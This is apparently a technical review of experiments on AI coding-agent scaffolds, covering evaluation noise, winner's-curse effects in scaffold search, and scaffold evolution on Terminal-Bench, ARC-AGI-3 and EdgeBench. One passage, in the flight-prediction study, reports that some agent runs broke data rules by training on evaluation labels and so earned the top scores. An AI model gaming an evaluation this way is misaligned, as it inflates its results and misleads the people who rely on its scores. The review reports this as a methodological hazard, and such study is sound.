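Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that would hold the model fixed and vary only the scaffold, but they haven't run it. An agent would work on the same tasks at four levels of scaffold. At the first it would have no tools, at the second it could run tests, at the third it could also search the code, and at the fourth it could write new tools during a run and keep them for later rounds. Every task would go through every round, even after a success, so that the later rounds wouldn't contain only the hardest tasks.

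At each level, the researchers would record the gain per round and the coverage, which is the share of tasks solved by at least one of $k$ attempts. They predict that gains will shrink and coverage will flatten at each of the three lower levels, but that coverage will flatten at a higher value when a level widens the range of tasks the model can solve. The plateau could rise during a run only at the top level, where the agent can extend its own tools. If coverage is the same at all four levels, these scaffolds don't widen that range, and auditing the model alone would be enough for them. The hypothesis also fails if gains at every level fade as they do for human programmers.

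Coverage is an imperfect measure of reach because it depends on the number of attempts, $k$. The agent might solve a task 1% of the time without a tool and 20% of the time with it. In ten attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 10% without the tool and 89% with it, which looks like new reach. In 500 attempts, both chances would be above 99%. The researchers would need to compare coverage levels at several values of $k$, because a gap that closes as $k$ grows means the tool only saved attempts.

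Higher coverage at a higher level would show that the lower plateau was a limit of the scaffold, but $V^*(W)$ would remain unknown, since a fifth level might do even better. Adding SOAR's retraining step would make the experiment more informative. If the original model stopped improving at the same coverage on every level, and a retrained version stopped at a higher coverage on every level, a model ceiling would be the most natural explanation.

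## Repeated scoring on SWE-bench Verified and scaffold search on contest mathematics

To compare two plateaus, a researcher has to know how much a score varies between runs of an unchanged system. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this by repeatedly running the same coding agents on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They used three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-Preview (Qwen3-32B with further training on coding) and the larger Devstral 2. They ran each model in their own minimal scaffold, nano-agent, and in a fuller one, R2E-Gym, at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

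The table gives the average share of tasks solved and the standard deviation between the ten runs, in percentage points.

| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 23.9 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | 0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral 2 | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 ± 1.5 |
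| Devstral 2 | 0 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best of ten identical runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 points higher than the worst, depending on the combination, so a single run could have given any score in that range. The range widens with more runs, which makes the standard deviation more useful. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points, and all twelve values were below the 2.2 points expected if each of the 500 tasks were decided by a coin flip.

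The noise comes from tasks that an agent solves only some of the time. In R2E-Gym at temperature 1.0, DeepSWE-Preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once and 15.5% every time, so it solved about 37% on some attempts but not others. For Devstral 2 in nano-agent at temperature 0.2, that share was about 27%, and its scores varied less between runs.

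Some differences in the table are far too large to be noise. Devstral 2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym. The gap doesn't come from the scaffolds' design alone, because nano-agent allowed 500 tool calls per task and R2E-Gym allowed 100. Still, a search that started from R2E-Gym and levelled off at 40% would have stopped far below what the model can do.

### Where the randomness comes from

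At any temperature above 0, a model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from the probabilities it has computed. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token, but runs can still differ. Computers round the result of each sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers also process requests in batches of varying size, which slightly changes the calculation. When two tokens are almost equally likely, these tiny differences can decide which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different text. Tools that respond at different speeds can add more variation.

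Bjarnason and colleagues recorded the token at which pairs of runs first differed. For DeepSWE-Preview in nano-agent, the median was the 5th token at temperature 1.0 and the 56th at temperature 0. In one example at temperature 0, two runs of Qwen3-32B on a task from the web framework Django matched for 93 tokens. Then the model wrote in one run that it would search for a particular class, and in the other that it would check the source code. In the first run, it searched a single file and later inserted its patch in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

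Setting the temperature to 0 therefore does not remove the noise from a search. At that setting, the standard deviation was above 1.5 points in three of the six combinations and exactly 1.5 in a fourth. It was higher than at the normal temperature in four of the six, though ten runs are too few to show that the increase is real. Temperature 0 can also lower the score, as it did for DeepSWE-Preview, by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other.

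These figures may not carry over to other agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to testing such systems, warns against treating the 2.2 to 6.0 point spread as a constant and advises measuring it in one's own setup. Both scaffolds in the experiment kept the whole conversation in context, whereas many commercial scaffolds summarise older parts, which could add noise.

### Why half the gain needs four times the runs

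Averaging $n$ runs divides the standard deviation of a score by $\sqrt{n}$. When both agents run $n$ times, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single run's score. For 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, the true difference must be about 2.8 times the standard deviation of that difference. Solving for $n$ gives the formula of Zeng and colleagues without its $\tau^2$ term.

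With one run per agent and $\sigma$ at 1.5 points, the smallest gain that a comparison can reliably detect is 5.9 points. With four runs per agent it is 3.0 points, and with sixteen it is 1.5. Halving the detectable gain takes four times as many runs, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. A 2-point gain takes 9 runs per agent and a 1-point gain takes 36. The number of runs needed also depends heavily on $\sigma$. At 0.7 points, the lowest value in the table, a 1-point gain takes 8 runs per agent, and at 1.8 points it takes 51.

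Few loops have enough compute to do this for every candidate. The runs of the two smaller models took about 3,500 GPU-hours, or 44 for each pass over the 500 tasks. A search with 80 candidates and 9 passes each would need about 31,500 GPU-hours if its agents used as much compute. A search that scores each candidate only once will often choose wrongly. If one scaffold is truly 2 points better than another and $\sigma$ is 1.5, the worse one scores higher about one time in six, and nearly one time in three if the true difference is 1 point.

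Current practice falls between one run and 36. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), which proposes a cheaper way to compare coding agents, the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five attempts per task. At the noise level of SWE-bench Verified, five runs per agent could be enough to detect a difference of about 2.7 points.

Measuring the noise once and reusing the figure can save money. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) ran eight unmodified settings three times each. It then ran 15 modified versions only once each and judged the results against the noise of the matching originals, assuming the modifications had not changed the noise. To check that assumption, it repeated nine other modified versions.

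This shortcut is riskier in a scaffold search, because the scaffold affects the noise. Qwen3-32B at its normal temperature had a standard deviation of 0.7 points in nano-agent and 1.4 in R2E-Gym. Three runs also give a poor estimate of the spread, since the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one.

### Scaffold search on AIME problems

In *ShinkaEvolve*, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) used their system to design scaffolds to help gpt-4.1-nano solve the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. A scaffold could call the model at most ten times per problem. The search ran for 75 generations and scored each candidate on three passes over the problems. The best scaffold used seven calls. Three "experts" with different instructions each solved the problem, a sceptical reviewer checked each solution, and an editor wrote the final answer. Lange and colleagues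 reported that this scaffold clearly outperformed hand-designed ones, including majority voting, which returns the model's most common answer over several attempts.

Gideoni and colleagues compared that result with scaffolds from ADAS, an earlier system in which a language model programs new agents, and from independent random sampling, the simpler of their two baselines for the mathematical bounds. All three methods used the 2024 problems to choose a scaffold, with three passes per candidate, and the 2025 problems as held-out tasks. For comparison, they also wrote scaffolds that take a majority vote of five or ten answers.

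The scores of all three searched scaffolds fell by more than 10% from the 2024 problems to the 2025 problems. The majority vote's score fell by about 5%, and it scored higher than all three on the 2025 problems. Nobody had picked the majority vote for its 2024 score, so its drop roughly measures how much harder the 2025 problems were for the model. The rest of the searched scaffolds' drop, 5% or more, probably came from choosing them for their 2024 scores.

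Noise alone could explain a loss of that size. Gideoni and colleagues collected 100 answers per problem from a majority vote of five and used them to simulate repeated scoring. It took about 60 passes to bring the standard deviation of a score down to half a point. Since the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of passes, it is about 3.9 points for a single pass and 2.2 for the average of three. If the 75 candidates in a search were all equally good, the best three-pass average would be about 5.4 points too high on average. Real candidates differ in quality, so the expected inflation is smaller, and some of the loss may come from scaffolds that suited those 30 problems.

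The searches plateaued before reaching the limit of either the frozen model or the search space. A hand-written majority vote of ten used the same model and did better on the new problems than the scaffolds the searches found. The vote was also inside the search space, since it stays within the limit of ten calls and takes only a few lines of Python.

The same noise affected comparisons between the search methods. Random sampling looked best after three passes. Gideoni and colleagues then scored the chosen scaffolds ten times, and the 2024 scores of all three scaffolds found by search fell below the original figures. The estimated chance that ShinkaEvolve's scaffold beats random sampling's on one pass was 0.49. With ten scores for each, that estimate has a standard error of about 0.13, so a real gap of three or four points in either direction is still possible. The rescoring removes the evidence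 that one method was better, though it doesn't prove that the methods are equal.

The methods are harder to compare because they used different models to propose scaffolds. ADAS used GPT-4o, because Gemini 2.5 Pro often wrote scaffolds that crashed under that system, so ADAS's weaker result may reflect a weaker proposer. Random sampling used only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while ShinkaEvolve combined three models. The comparison between these two is probably fairer, and Robert Lange, the lead developer of ShinkaEvolve, helped with the ShinkaEvolve runs.

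### Re-scoring the best candidates

Scoring every candidate 60 times would take 20 times as much computation as the usual three passes. Gideoni and colleagues instead recommend a cascade, in which the loop gives every candidate a small evaluation and then gives only the promising ones a larger one. They don't prescribe a cut-off, because the right one depends on the case. Suppose a search has 75 candidates and re-scores the best 15. Three passes for each candidate make 225, and ten new passes for each of the 15 finalists add 150. The total of 375 is half the 750 needed to give every candidate ten passes. At ten model calls per problem, it is at most 112,500 calls instead of 225,000.

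The cascade works because a score that takes little compute is good enough to reject bad candidates. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, faced a similar choice when they searched for training data instead of scaffolds. They compared six ways of rewriting training tasks with the original tasks, retrained a small model on each version and scored each resulting model three times on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Each average had a standard error of about 1.5 points. Rewriting the tasks to be harder cut the score from 20.7% to 10.7%, a drop that was easy to detect with three passes. The best rewrite scored 24.3%, but the best of six options could easily lead by that much through luck. Across all three benchmarks combined, no rewrite reliably beat the original.

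Raoof and colleagues also ranked 95 sources of training tasks, and the top-ranked source scored lower when it appeared again as a baseline in the next experiment. Its scores on three benchmarks fell from 32.3% to 30.7%, from 17.6% to 14.8% and from 6.4% to 4.5%. Each drop could be due to chance, but the winner's curse predicts that all three scores would fall.

The second stage of a cascade needs fresh scores. If three lucky passes put a candidate 5 points above its true level, averaging them with ten new passes would still leave it about 1.2 points too high. Even with fresh scores, the best of 15 equally good finalists would score about 2 points above its true level, compared with 5.4 for the best of 75 in the original search. The final reported score should therefore come from another set of runs, preferably on new problems. Gideoni and colleagues advise stricter cascades for searches with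 more candidates.

In the contest mathematics experiment, adding a cascade to random sampling produced a scaffold that held up on the 2025 problems. Its estimated chance of beating a majority vote of ten calls was 49.5%, whereas the scaffold chosen without the cascade had clearly lost. The proposer was still Gemini 2.5 Pro writing programs without feedback, so it had been able to write a good scaffold all along, and the original scoring had failed to identify it. The cascade did not find anything better than the majority vote. That could mean ten calls to this model can't do much better, but one search with one proposer is weak evidence of a limit.

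The first stage of a cascade can also use too few attempts. *EvoAlloc* (2026) describes a system that decides which candidates get a full evaluation, and one of its tests is the same 30-problem search. Each candidate first attempts 8 problems once, and a model then decides whether to stop or run the full three passes over all 30. The first stage uses only 8 attempts, compared with 90 for the full evaluation, and its score has a standard deviation of about 7.5 points if the noise resembles that of the majority vote. With a fixed passing score, a candidate whose true accuracy is 5 points above it would fail about one time in four. The first stage also always uses the first 8 problems, and AIME papers run roughly from easy to hard, so it may be a poor guide to performance on the difficult ones.

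*EvoAlloc* uses its first stage to save money and does not check the winner further. The final score comes from the same 30 problems as the search, so the winner's curse affects it fully. The example scaffold that the paper prints from its search is itself a majority vote, which asks for eight solutions at three temperatures and returns the most common answer.

### Probability of improvement and of dominance

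Gideoni and colleagues recommend two measures for comparing the re-scored candidates. The probability of improvement, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2021 for reinforcement learning, is the chance that a random score of method $A$ beats a random score of method $B$. With $N$ scores for each,

$$P(A > B) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} S(a_i, b_j)$$

where $S$ is 1 if $a_i$ is higher, ½ if the scores tie and 0 if $b_j$ is higher. Suppose $A$ scored 50, 52 and 54, and $B$ scored 49, 52 and 53. Of the nine pairs, $A$ wins five and ties one, so the probability of improvement is 5.5/9, or 0.61. (Gideoni and colleagues print a simpler sum over $N$ matched pairs. Ten pairs can only give multiples of 0.05, so their figure of 0.49 probably came from all 100.)

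The measure is the probability that $A$ wins a single round, so it depends on how noisy a round is. If one pass over 30 AIME problems has a standard deviation of 3.9 points, a scaffold that is truly 2 points better than its rival has a probability of improvement of 0.64. If each score were an average of 60 passes, the same scaffold would win almost every time. A probability of 0.6 can therefore reflect a tiny advantage on a precise test or a useful one on a noisy test, and readers need to know the size of the round to interpret it.

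The probability of dominance extends the idea to several rivals. It is the chance that a random score from one method beats random scores from all the other methods at once. Tied methods share the credit, although the printed formula leaves the method itself out of the count of tied methods and so gives it full credit for a two-way tie. With 15 finalists and ten scores each, there are $10^{15}$ combinations, so a program draws combinations at random and counts the wins. If all 15 finalists were equally good, each would have a probability of about 1/15, while a scaffold with a large real lead would have a much higher probability than the others.

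Neither measure removes noise, because both use the same scores as an average would, but they do show when a winner barely stands out. Gideoni and colleagues prefer them to significance tests, which reduce the outcome to a yes or a no, and also ask for 95% confidence intervals. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend using a calculation based on a significance test to choose the number of runs. This is compatible with the advice from Gideoni and colleagues, which concerns how to describe the results rather than how many runs to do.

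### Three hundred answers to thirty questions

For a final report, Gideoni and colleagues recommend an effective test set of at least 300 questions. On the AIME, this means ten passes over one year's 30 problems, which reduces the standard deviation to about 1.2 points. But 300 answers to 30 questions are less informative than answers to 300 different questions. If the model solves around 40% of the problems and its answers vary as much as in the simulation, the choice of problems alone adds about 8 points of error to any claim about contest problems in general, and extra passes don't reduce this error.

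*MLExpert*, whose search also built scaffolds around gpt-4.1-nano, spread a similar number of attempts over more problems. It ran each final scaffold three times on 90 problems from three held-out years, for 270 attempts. It compared two versions of the outer model that writes the scaffolds, one fine-tuned on examples and one trained further with reinforcement learning. The first version's scaffold solved 38.1% of the held-out problems, and the second's solved 43.7% but used more calls per problem.

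The second scaffold did better in all three years, including 2026. The solver can't have memorised the 2026 problems, because they didn't exist when OpenAI released it. With the noise estimated above, the 5.6-point gap is about three standard errors, so evaluation noise is an unlikely explanation. Run-to-run variance could still explain the gap, because each version of the outer model produced only one scaffold, and the second version might have had a lucky search.

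### Choosing one program or ranking the methods

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) separated those two kinds of variation by repeating each setting 52 times. They gave coding agents a program that predicts which US flights will leave late. Each agent could run up to 40 experiments to improve the program, and the result was then scored on a hidden set of a million flights. The score, AUC, is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. They tested three agents with two models each, for 312 runs in all.

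With so many flights, evaluation noise was tiny. Re-running a finished program changed its score by about 0.0002, and the choice of flights added an uncertainty of about 0.0005. Run-to-run variance was much larger. Scores from runs of the same agent and model had a typical standard deviation of 0.0107, which was more than the 0.0095 gap between the best average and the worst.

Under these conditions, choosing the best of three programs improved the typical result by 0.0081, and a perfect selector that could see the hidden scores would have done no better. On AIME, however, the scores were so noisy that luck mostly determined which program scored highest.

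But the large spread between runs made the agents hard to rank. Comparisons of three runs on the same model put the weaker agent ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that telling two of the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. A team with a precise score can therefore pick a good program after a few attempts, but it can't tell from those attempts which search method is better.

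One danger of precise scores is that they reliably reward cheating. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on using data, for example by training on the labelled flights meant only for evaluation, and these ten included the seven highest scores. The best-of-three policy worked because it first excluded the programs that broke the rules. The gains were also partly specific to the year of the test data. On flights from the following year, the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting code.

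The same experiment quantifies the risk of testing for a model ceiling with a single upgrade. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka replaced one model with a larger one from the same family and ran each of the three agents another 52 times. The average score rose by 0.0091, about seven standard errors, so the larger model was better. Yet comparing one run of each model would have favoured the smaller one 28% of the time. One agent gained 0.0152, and the other two each gained less than half of that. A researcher who upgraded the model once, in one scaffold, could easily have seen no improvement and blamed the test or the search.

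## Scaffold evolution on Terminal-Bench with equal compute and unseen tasks

A search that scores five scaffolds on the same tasks also attempts every task five times. Some of its gain may come from the extra attempts alone, and five attempts per task with an unchanged scaffold could produce that part of the gain. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, using Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revision of the 89 command-line tasks that repairs 28 of them. They used three frozen models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and averaged two runs of every experiment.

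### Four ways to spend five attempts

Wang and colleagues compared four methods. Each had five attempts per task and started from the same scaffold, which gave the model only a shell.

Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts with the starting scaffold. Sequential refinement uses the same scaffold, but the model reads a summary of the previous attempt before each new one. In each round of scaffold evolution, the model attempts all 89 tasks with the current scaffold, a debugging agent reports what went wrong, and another agent reads the reports and edits the scaffold. The first round uses the starting scaffold, so five rounds produce only four new ones. Per-task adaptation runs a similar loop on each task separately, so every task ends up with its own scaffold.

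The experimenters ran each method with and without access to the benchmark's own tests. Without the tests, the model picks the attempt it rates best from the parallel samples, and the other methods use their latest attempt or scaffold. With the tests, parallel sampling returns any attempt that passed, evolution keeps the scaffold that solved the most tasks, and the methods that revise an attempt or scaffold are also told whether the last attempt passed.

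The table gives the averages over the three models, as percentages of tasks solved.

| Method | Without tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, solved at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Evolving one scaffold for all tasks | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
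| Adapting a scaffold to each task | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without tests, parallel sampling gained 4.1 points and improved all three models, while evolution finished slightly below the scaffold it started from. GPT-5.4 lost the most, falling from 75.3% to 69.7%. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that revising a scaffold on the model's own judgement can harm a strong model. The drop could also be noise. If results on Terminal-Bench tasks vary about as much as those on the SWE-bench tasks in the previous section, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 3.6 points. GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.4% with the starting scaffold in one experiment and 56.9% with the same scaffold in the other.

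With tests, the headline gap between parallel sampling (82.0%) and evolution (69.7%) overstates the case against evolution. Parallel sampling has the same score in both right-hand columns because its "single" answer is whichever of five attempts passed, while evolution's 69.7% does not benefit from this selection. In the last column, where every method gets five tries, the gap shrinks to 3 points, and nearly all of it comes from GPT-5.4 mini (74.1% against 64.6%). With GPT-5.4, evolution was ahead, 89.3% to 87.1%. Four rounds of scaffold editing seem to have added nothing to what five plain attempts would have achieved, rather than lowering the score by 12 points.

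The parallel samples also show the value of a reliable checker. Selecting an attempt known to have passed, whenever there was one, raised the score by 14.4 points over a single attempt. When the model had to choose among its own attempts, the gain was 4.1 points. The other 10.3 points were lost on tasks where the model had written a correct answer but chose a different one.

### Failures on tasks that the model can solve

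Five rounds is a short search, so Wang and colleagues repeated the experiments with ten, using only Claude Opus 4.6. Evolution with tests went from 73.0% to 73.6% on pass@1, which looks like a plateau. Per-task adaptation scored highest, with 90.5% on pass@1 and 94.4% of tasks solved at least once. Its leads over sequential refinement were 0.9 and 1.3 points, about one task, which Wang and colleagues attributed to variation between runs.

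The ten-attempt results show that the plateau at 73.6% was not the limit of what the model can do on these tasks. With the starting scaffold, the model solved 68.5% of tasks on one attempt and 88.7% at least once in ten. About 11 points of its failures come from tasks it never solved, and the other 20 from tasks it sometimes solves. A scaffold that only made the agent more consistent could therefore raise its score a lot without adding any new ability. Wang and colleagues suggest that the remaining failures may come from the model's reasoning and that a shell and a basic prompt are enough for most solvable tasks. This is plausible for the handful of tasks that every method failed, but it doesn't explain the tasks solved in some attempts and failed in others.

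The edits were sensible. The editing agent usually began by adding rules to the prompt, such as saving results early and copying fragile files before changing them. When the rules stopped helping, it wrote code to enforce them, including a counter that reminded the task agent to finish and a check that blocked it from stopping while output was missing. In per-task adaptation, most edits recorded facts about one task. On a database-recovery task, for example, the task agent opened the damaged database before backing it up, which destroyed the log it was supposed to repair. The next scaffold told it to copy the files first, and it passed from then on.

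Such notes save the agent from repeating a mistake, but they seldom apply to other tasks. A scaffold that stored all 89 sets of notes and looked up the right set for each task would probably score close to 90% on these tasks, but nobody would expect it to help on others. The model ceiling is defined for given tasks, so even a scaffold full of memorised answers counts towards it, but a loop meant to produce a better agent needs a stricter test.

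### Thirty-four unseen tasks

For that test, Wang and colleagues split the benchmark into 45 tasks for evolving scaffolds, 10 for choosing the best one, and 34 held out from both steps. Evolution had access to the tests for its 45 tasks. They then ran the chosen scaffold on the 34 held-out tasks.

| Model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3 | 64.5 | +1.2 |
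| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 72.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4 | 53.0 | −1.4 |
| Average | 63.2 | 63.2 | 0.0 |

Two runs of 34 tasks make 68 attempts, each worth about 1.5 points, so each change equals about one attempt or none. Ten rounds with Claude Opus 4.6 did no better, with 63.0% against 63.3%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the method overfits severely to the tasks it searches on, but their results support a simpler reading, that there was little gain to lose on new tasks whether or not the loop had overfitted. Evolution had raised pass@1 by only 2.1 points on the full benchmark, where the search and the final score used the same tasks. The larger gains that vanished, shown in the last column of the first table, came from counting five attempts.

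The average change of zero is also imprecise. Under the same noise assumption as before, its standard error is about 3.3 points, so a true gain of 4 or 5 points could easily produce this table. The scores used to choose the scaffold were even noisier, because with 10 tasks and one attempt at each, they move in steps of 10 points and have a standard deviation of about 10 points. If one of the four new scaffolds was a few points better than the rest, the loop had little chance of identifying it. The experiment therefore shows that this procedure didn't deliver a better scaffold, but the proposer may still have written one.

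### Paying once or paying for every task

The main objection to the comparison concerns cost. A team pays for an evolved scaffold once and can then use it on any number of tasks, whereas parallel sampling costs five attempts on every task, forever. Evolving a scaffold over 89 tasks for five rounds takes 445 attempts. After that, each new task takes one. Five parallel attempts per task cost more in total from the 112th new task onwards, and for 1,000 new tasks the bill is 5,000 attempts against 1,445. (These figures leave out the cost of writing the edits, as Wang and colleagues did because it is small next to the cost of an attempt.)

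The 82.0% for parallel sampling also depends on having the benchmark's tests when the agent does the task, and someone who asks an agent to recover a database rarely has a test for the answer. Evolution needs tests only during the search. For an agent in use, the relevant figure for parallel sampling is therefore the 72.3% it scores without tests, which is 4.1 points better than a single attempt but costs five times as much.

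Both objections are right about what a fair comparison would look like, but they help evolution only if the evolved scaffold is better on new tasks. In the held-out experiment it wasn't measurably better, so keeping the starting scaffold without any search would have used the least compute. However, the experiment was too small to exclude a 4-point gain, and an evolved scaffold that kept a gain of that size would match parallel sampling with a fifth of the compute per task. Wang and colleagues left the other methods out of the held-out experiment because those methods produce nothing reusable. But parallel sampling without tests needs no training tasks, so they could also have run it on the 34 unseen tasks to measure how much five attempts help there.

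Another weakness is that the evolution results rest on one method, Agentic Harness Engineering. Wang and colleagues had good reason to switch off the part that looks for scaffolds from outside sources, since it brings in scaffolds already tuned to the benchmark. But the loop they tested is therefore weaker than the published system. Other loops propose and accept changes differently and might do better or worse.

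### Games where changing the scaffold helped

Wang and colleagues then turned to games, where they thought a scaffold might matter more. The agent had at most 2,000 actions in each of the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. It started with VISTA, an elaborate scaffold for reading game screens, with VISTA's memory switched off. In one condition, the scaffold stayed fixed while the agent kept refining its play. In another, the agent could keep and edit notes as it played. In a third, it could also write itself tools and instructions.

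| Model | Fixed scaffold | Agent edits notes | Agent also writes tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 25.9 | 38.2 |

The reported gain of 80% is the relative rise from the first column to the last, 34 points for one model and 17 for the other. Part of it comes from how ARC-AGI-3 scores a level:

$$\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{a_{\text{human}}}{a_{\text{agent}}}\right)^2\right)$$

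Here $a_{\text{human}}$ and $a_{\text{agent}}$ are the numbers of actions that the human baseline and the agent took. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 0.25, and it scores 1 if a new tool halves its actions. The number of levels completed rose less, by a little under 40% with either model. The rest of the gain came from using fewer actions and from the extra weight on later levels.

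Noise is unlikely to explain the difference. Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher with the fully editable scaffold on 19 games, lower on 4 and the same on 2. GPT-5.6 Terra scored higher on 18 and lower on 6. If editing made no difference, a split at least as lopsided as 19 to 4 would occur about once in 400 experiments.

The game tr87, in which the player matches small symbols that may have been rotated or mirrored, shows what the tools added. With notes alone, GPT-5.6 Terra misjudged the size of the symbols and began trying combinations one by one. After 1,415 actions it was still on the second of six levels. When it could write tools, it made one that read the symbols from the pixels and compared them in every orientation, and it finished the whole game in 256 actions. The model could produce the solution all along, but the fixed scaffold gave it no dependable way to read the board, so a flat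 score on that game would have reflected a limit of the search space rather than the model.

The Terminal-Bench experiments looked for a different kind of gain. Here the winning method, per-task adaptation, gave each game its own scaffold, and nobody tested whether tools from one game help in the next. The methods also had equal budgets only for game actions. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about 11 tools per game and ran them about 132 times, and none of these calls counted as actions. In one puzzle, it wrote a program that searched through possible moves before playing any. This is an advantage when actions are scarce, but the comparison gives little evidence about which method does more with the same number of tokens.

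The other benchmark, EdgeBench, has the stricter budget. Wang and colleagues used five of its tasks, in which the agent writes a program to play a strategy or simulation game and can submit it repeatedly for a score. Each method had 12 hours, including any time spent editing the scaffold. The fixed scaffolds were the commercial coding tools Claude Code and Codex. Adapting the scaffold raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 (13%) with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 (9%) with GPT-5.4, an average gain of 11%. The adapted scaffold scored higher in seven of the ten pairings of model and game.

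Adaptation's lead depended on the length of the run. After two hours, GPT-5.4 averaged 32.8 with adaptation and 41.0 without it, so a shorter experiment would have given the opposite ranking. The theme-park game produced the clearest false ceiling in the study. With a fixed scaffold, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.4 after two hours and the same after twelve. With adaptation, it was still behind at hour four but reached 46.0 by hour six and finished at 47.8, so the plateau with the fixed scaffold was not the model's limit.

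Wang and colleagues offer three reasons why scaffold changes helped in games and not on Terminal-Bench. First, Terminal-Bench leaves less room to improve, since a plain attempt already succeeds more than two times in three, while the ARC-AGI-3 scores started at 43 and 21. The EdgeBench results fit this loosely. Claude Opus 4.8 gained nothing on the game where it already scored 88, but GPT-5.4 gained 4.5 points from a start of 81.5. Second, games depend more on adaptation, because the agent has to cope with unfamiliar worlds and develop its strategy as it plays. Third, games give graded feedback. The agent sees levels, scores and failed tests along the way, so it can tell whether a new tool works. A terminal task returns only a pass or a fail, so an edit that fixes half the problem looks the same as a useless one.

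The experiments don't show which reason matters most, because the models, starting scaffolds, budgets and editing procedures all changed along with the tasks. Room for improvement alone doesn't seem to be enough. Terminal-Bench had plenty of room on pass@1, since some tasks were solved on only some attempts, but its failures had no common cause that one tool could remove, as failures in several of the games did.

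A test can also lose its headroom as models improve. VISTA's developers report a perfect score on all 25 public games with the newer Claude Opus 5. Wang and colleagues deliberately chose weaker models, because the same comparison with Opus 5 would have had no room to show improvement.

### A second optimization on new tasks

A deployed scaffold faces another problem when new kinds of tasks appear and someone optimizes it again. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) tests three optimizers in this situation. RELAI-VCL came first, and all three researchers work at RELAI.ai, the company behind it. They have published the finished agents, so others can score them again.

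GPT-5.5 attempted 22 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, the version before the repairs. Each optimizer first had 200 attempts to improve the same starting agent on 12 of the tasks. The experimenters scored the resulting agent on those 12 and then, without further changes, on all 22. Each optimizer then had another 200 attempts, this time on all 22 tasks, and the experimenters scored its agent again.

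GEPA rewrote only the prompt because its code-editing version failed to produce a working candidate. In Meta-Harness, a coding agent edits the scaffold's code after reading earlier candidates and their scores. RELAI-VCL can change prompts, tools and code, and it rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already do.

The main result is the mean of the three pass rates, which was 76.4% for RELAI-VCL, 66.0% for GEPA, 64.6% for Meta-Harness and 58.7% for the unoptimized agent. The experimenters scored every task twice, so the percentages convert to small whole numbers of passes.

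| Agent | 12 tasks, after first search (of 24 attempts) | All 22, no further search (of 44) | Ten new tasks only (of 20) | All 22, after second search (of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimized | 15 | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| GEPA | 17 | 24 | 7 | 32 |
| Meta-Harness | 16 | 30 | 14 | 26 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 | 32 | 13 | 34 |

The column for the new tasks is the second column minus the first, which assumes that the experimenters reused their scores for the 12 old tasks. The result for RELAI-VCL matches the 65% they report. On unseen tasks, Meta-Harness was level with the winner, RELAI-VCL, or one attempt ahead. RELAI-VCL leads at every stage only because the transfer score includes the 12 tasks it had already trained on. Unseen tasks make up about 15% of the headline average, and the rest comes from tasks the optimizers had searched on.

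The evidence on overfitting is clearest for GEPA. Its prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first search and to 195 in the second, and much of it was lessons about particular tasks. GEPA then did worse on the new tasks than the unoptimized agent, though by only three successful attempts. Once its search included the new tasks, it came within two attempts of RELAI-VCL.

Meta-Harness made general repairs, such as handling malformed tool calls, and these carried over well. Its second search then seemed to stall. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi report that every new candidate did worse than the existing agent, and the final score fell by four attempts out of 44. They also describe a change that the second search accepted, so the loop apparently replaced a better agent with a worse one. The drop may be noise, but if it isn't, the acceptance rule is a more likely cause than the model.

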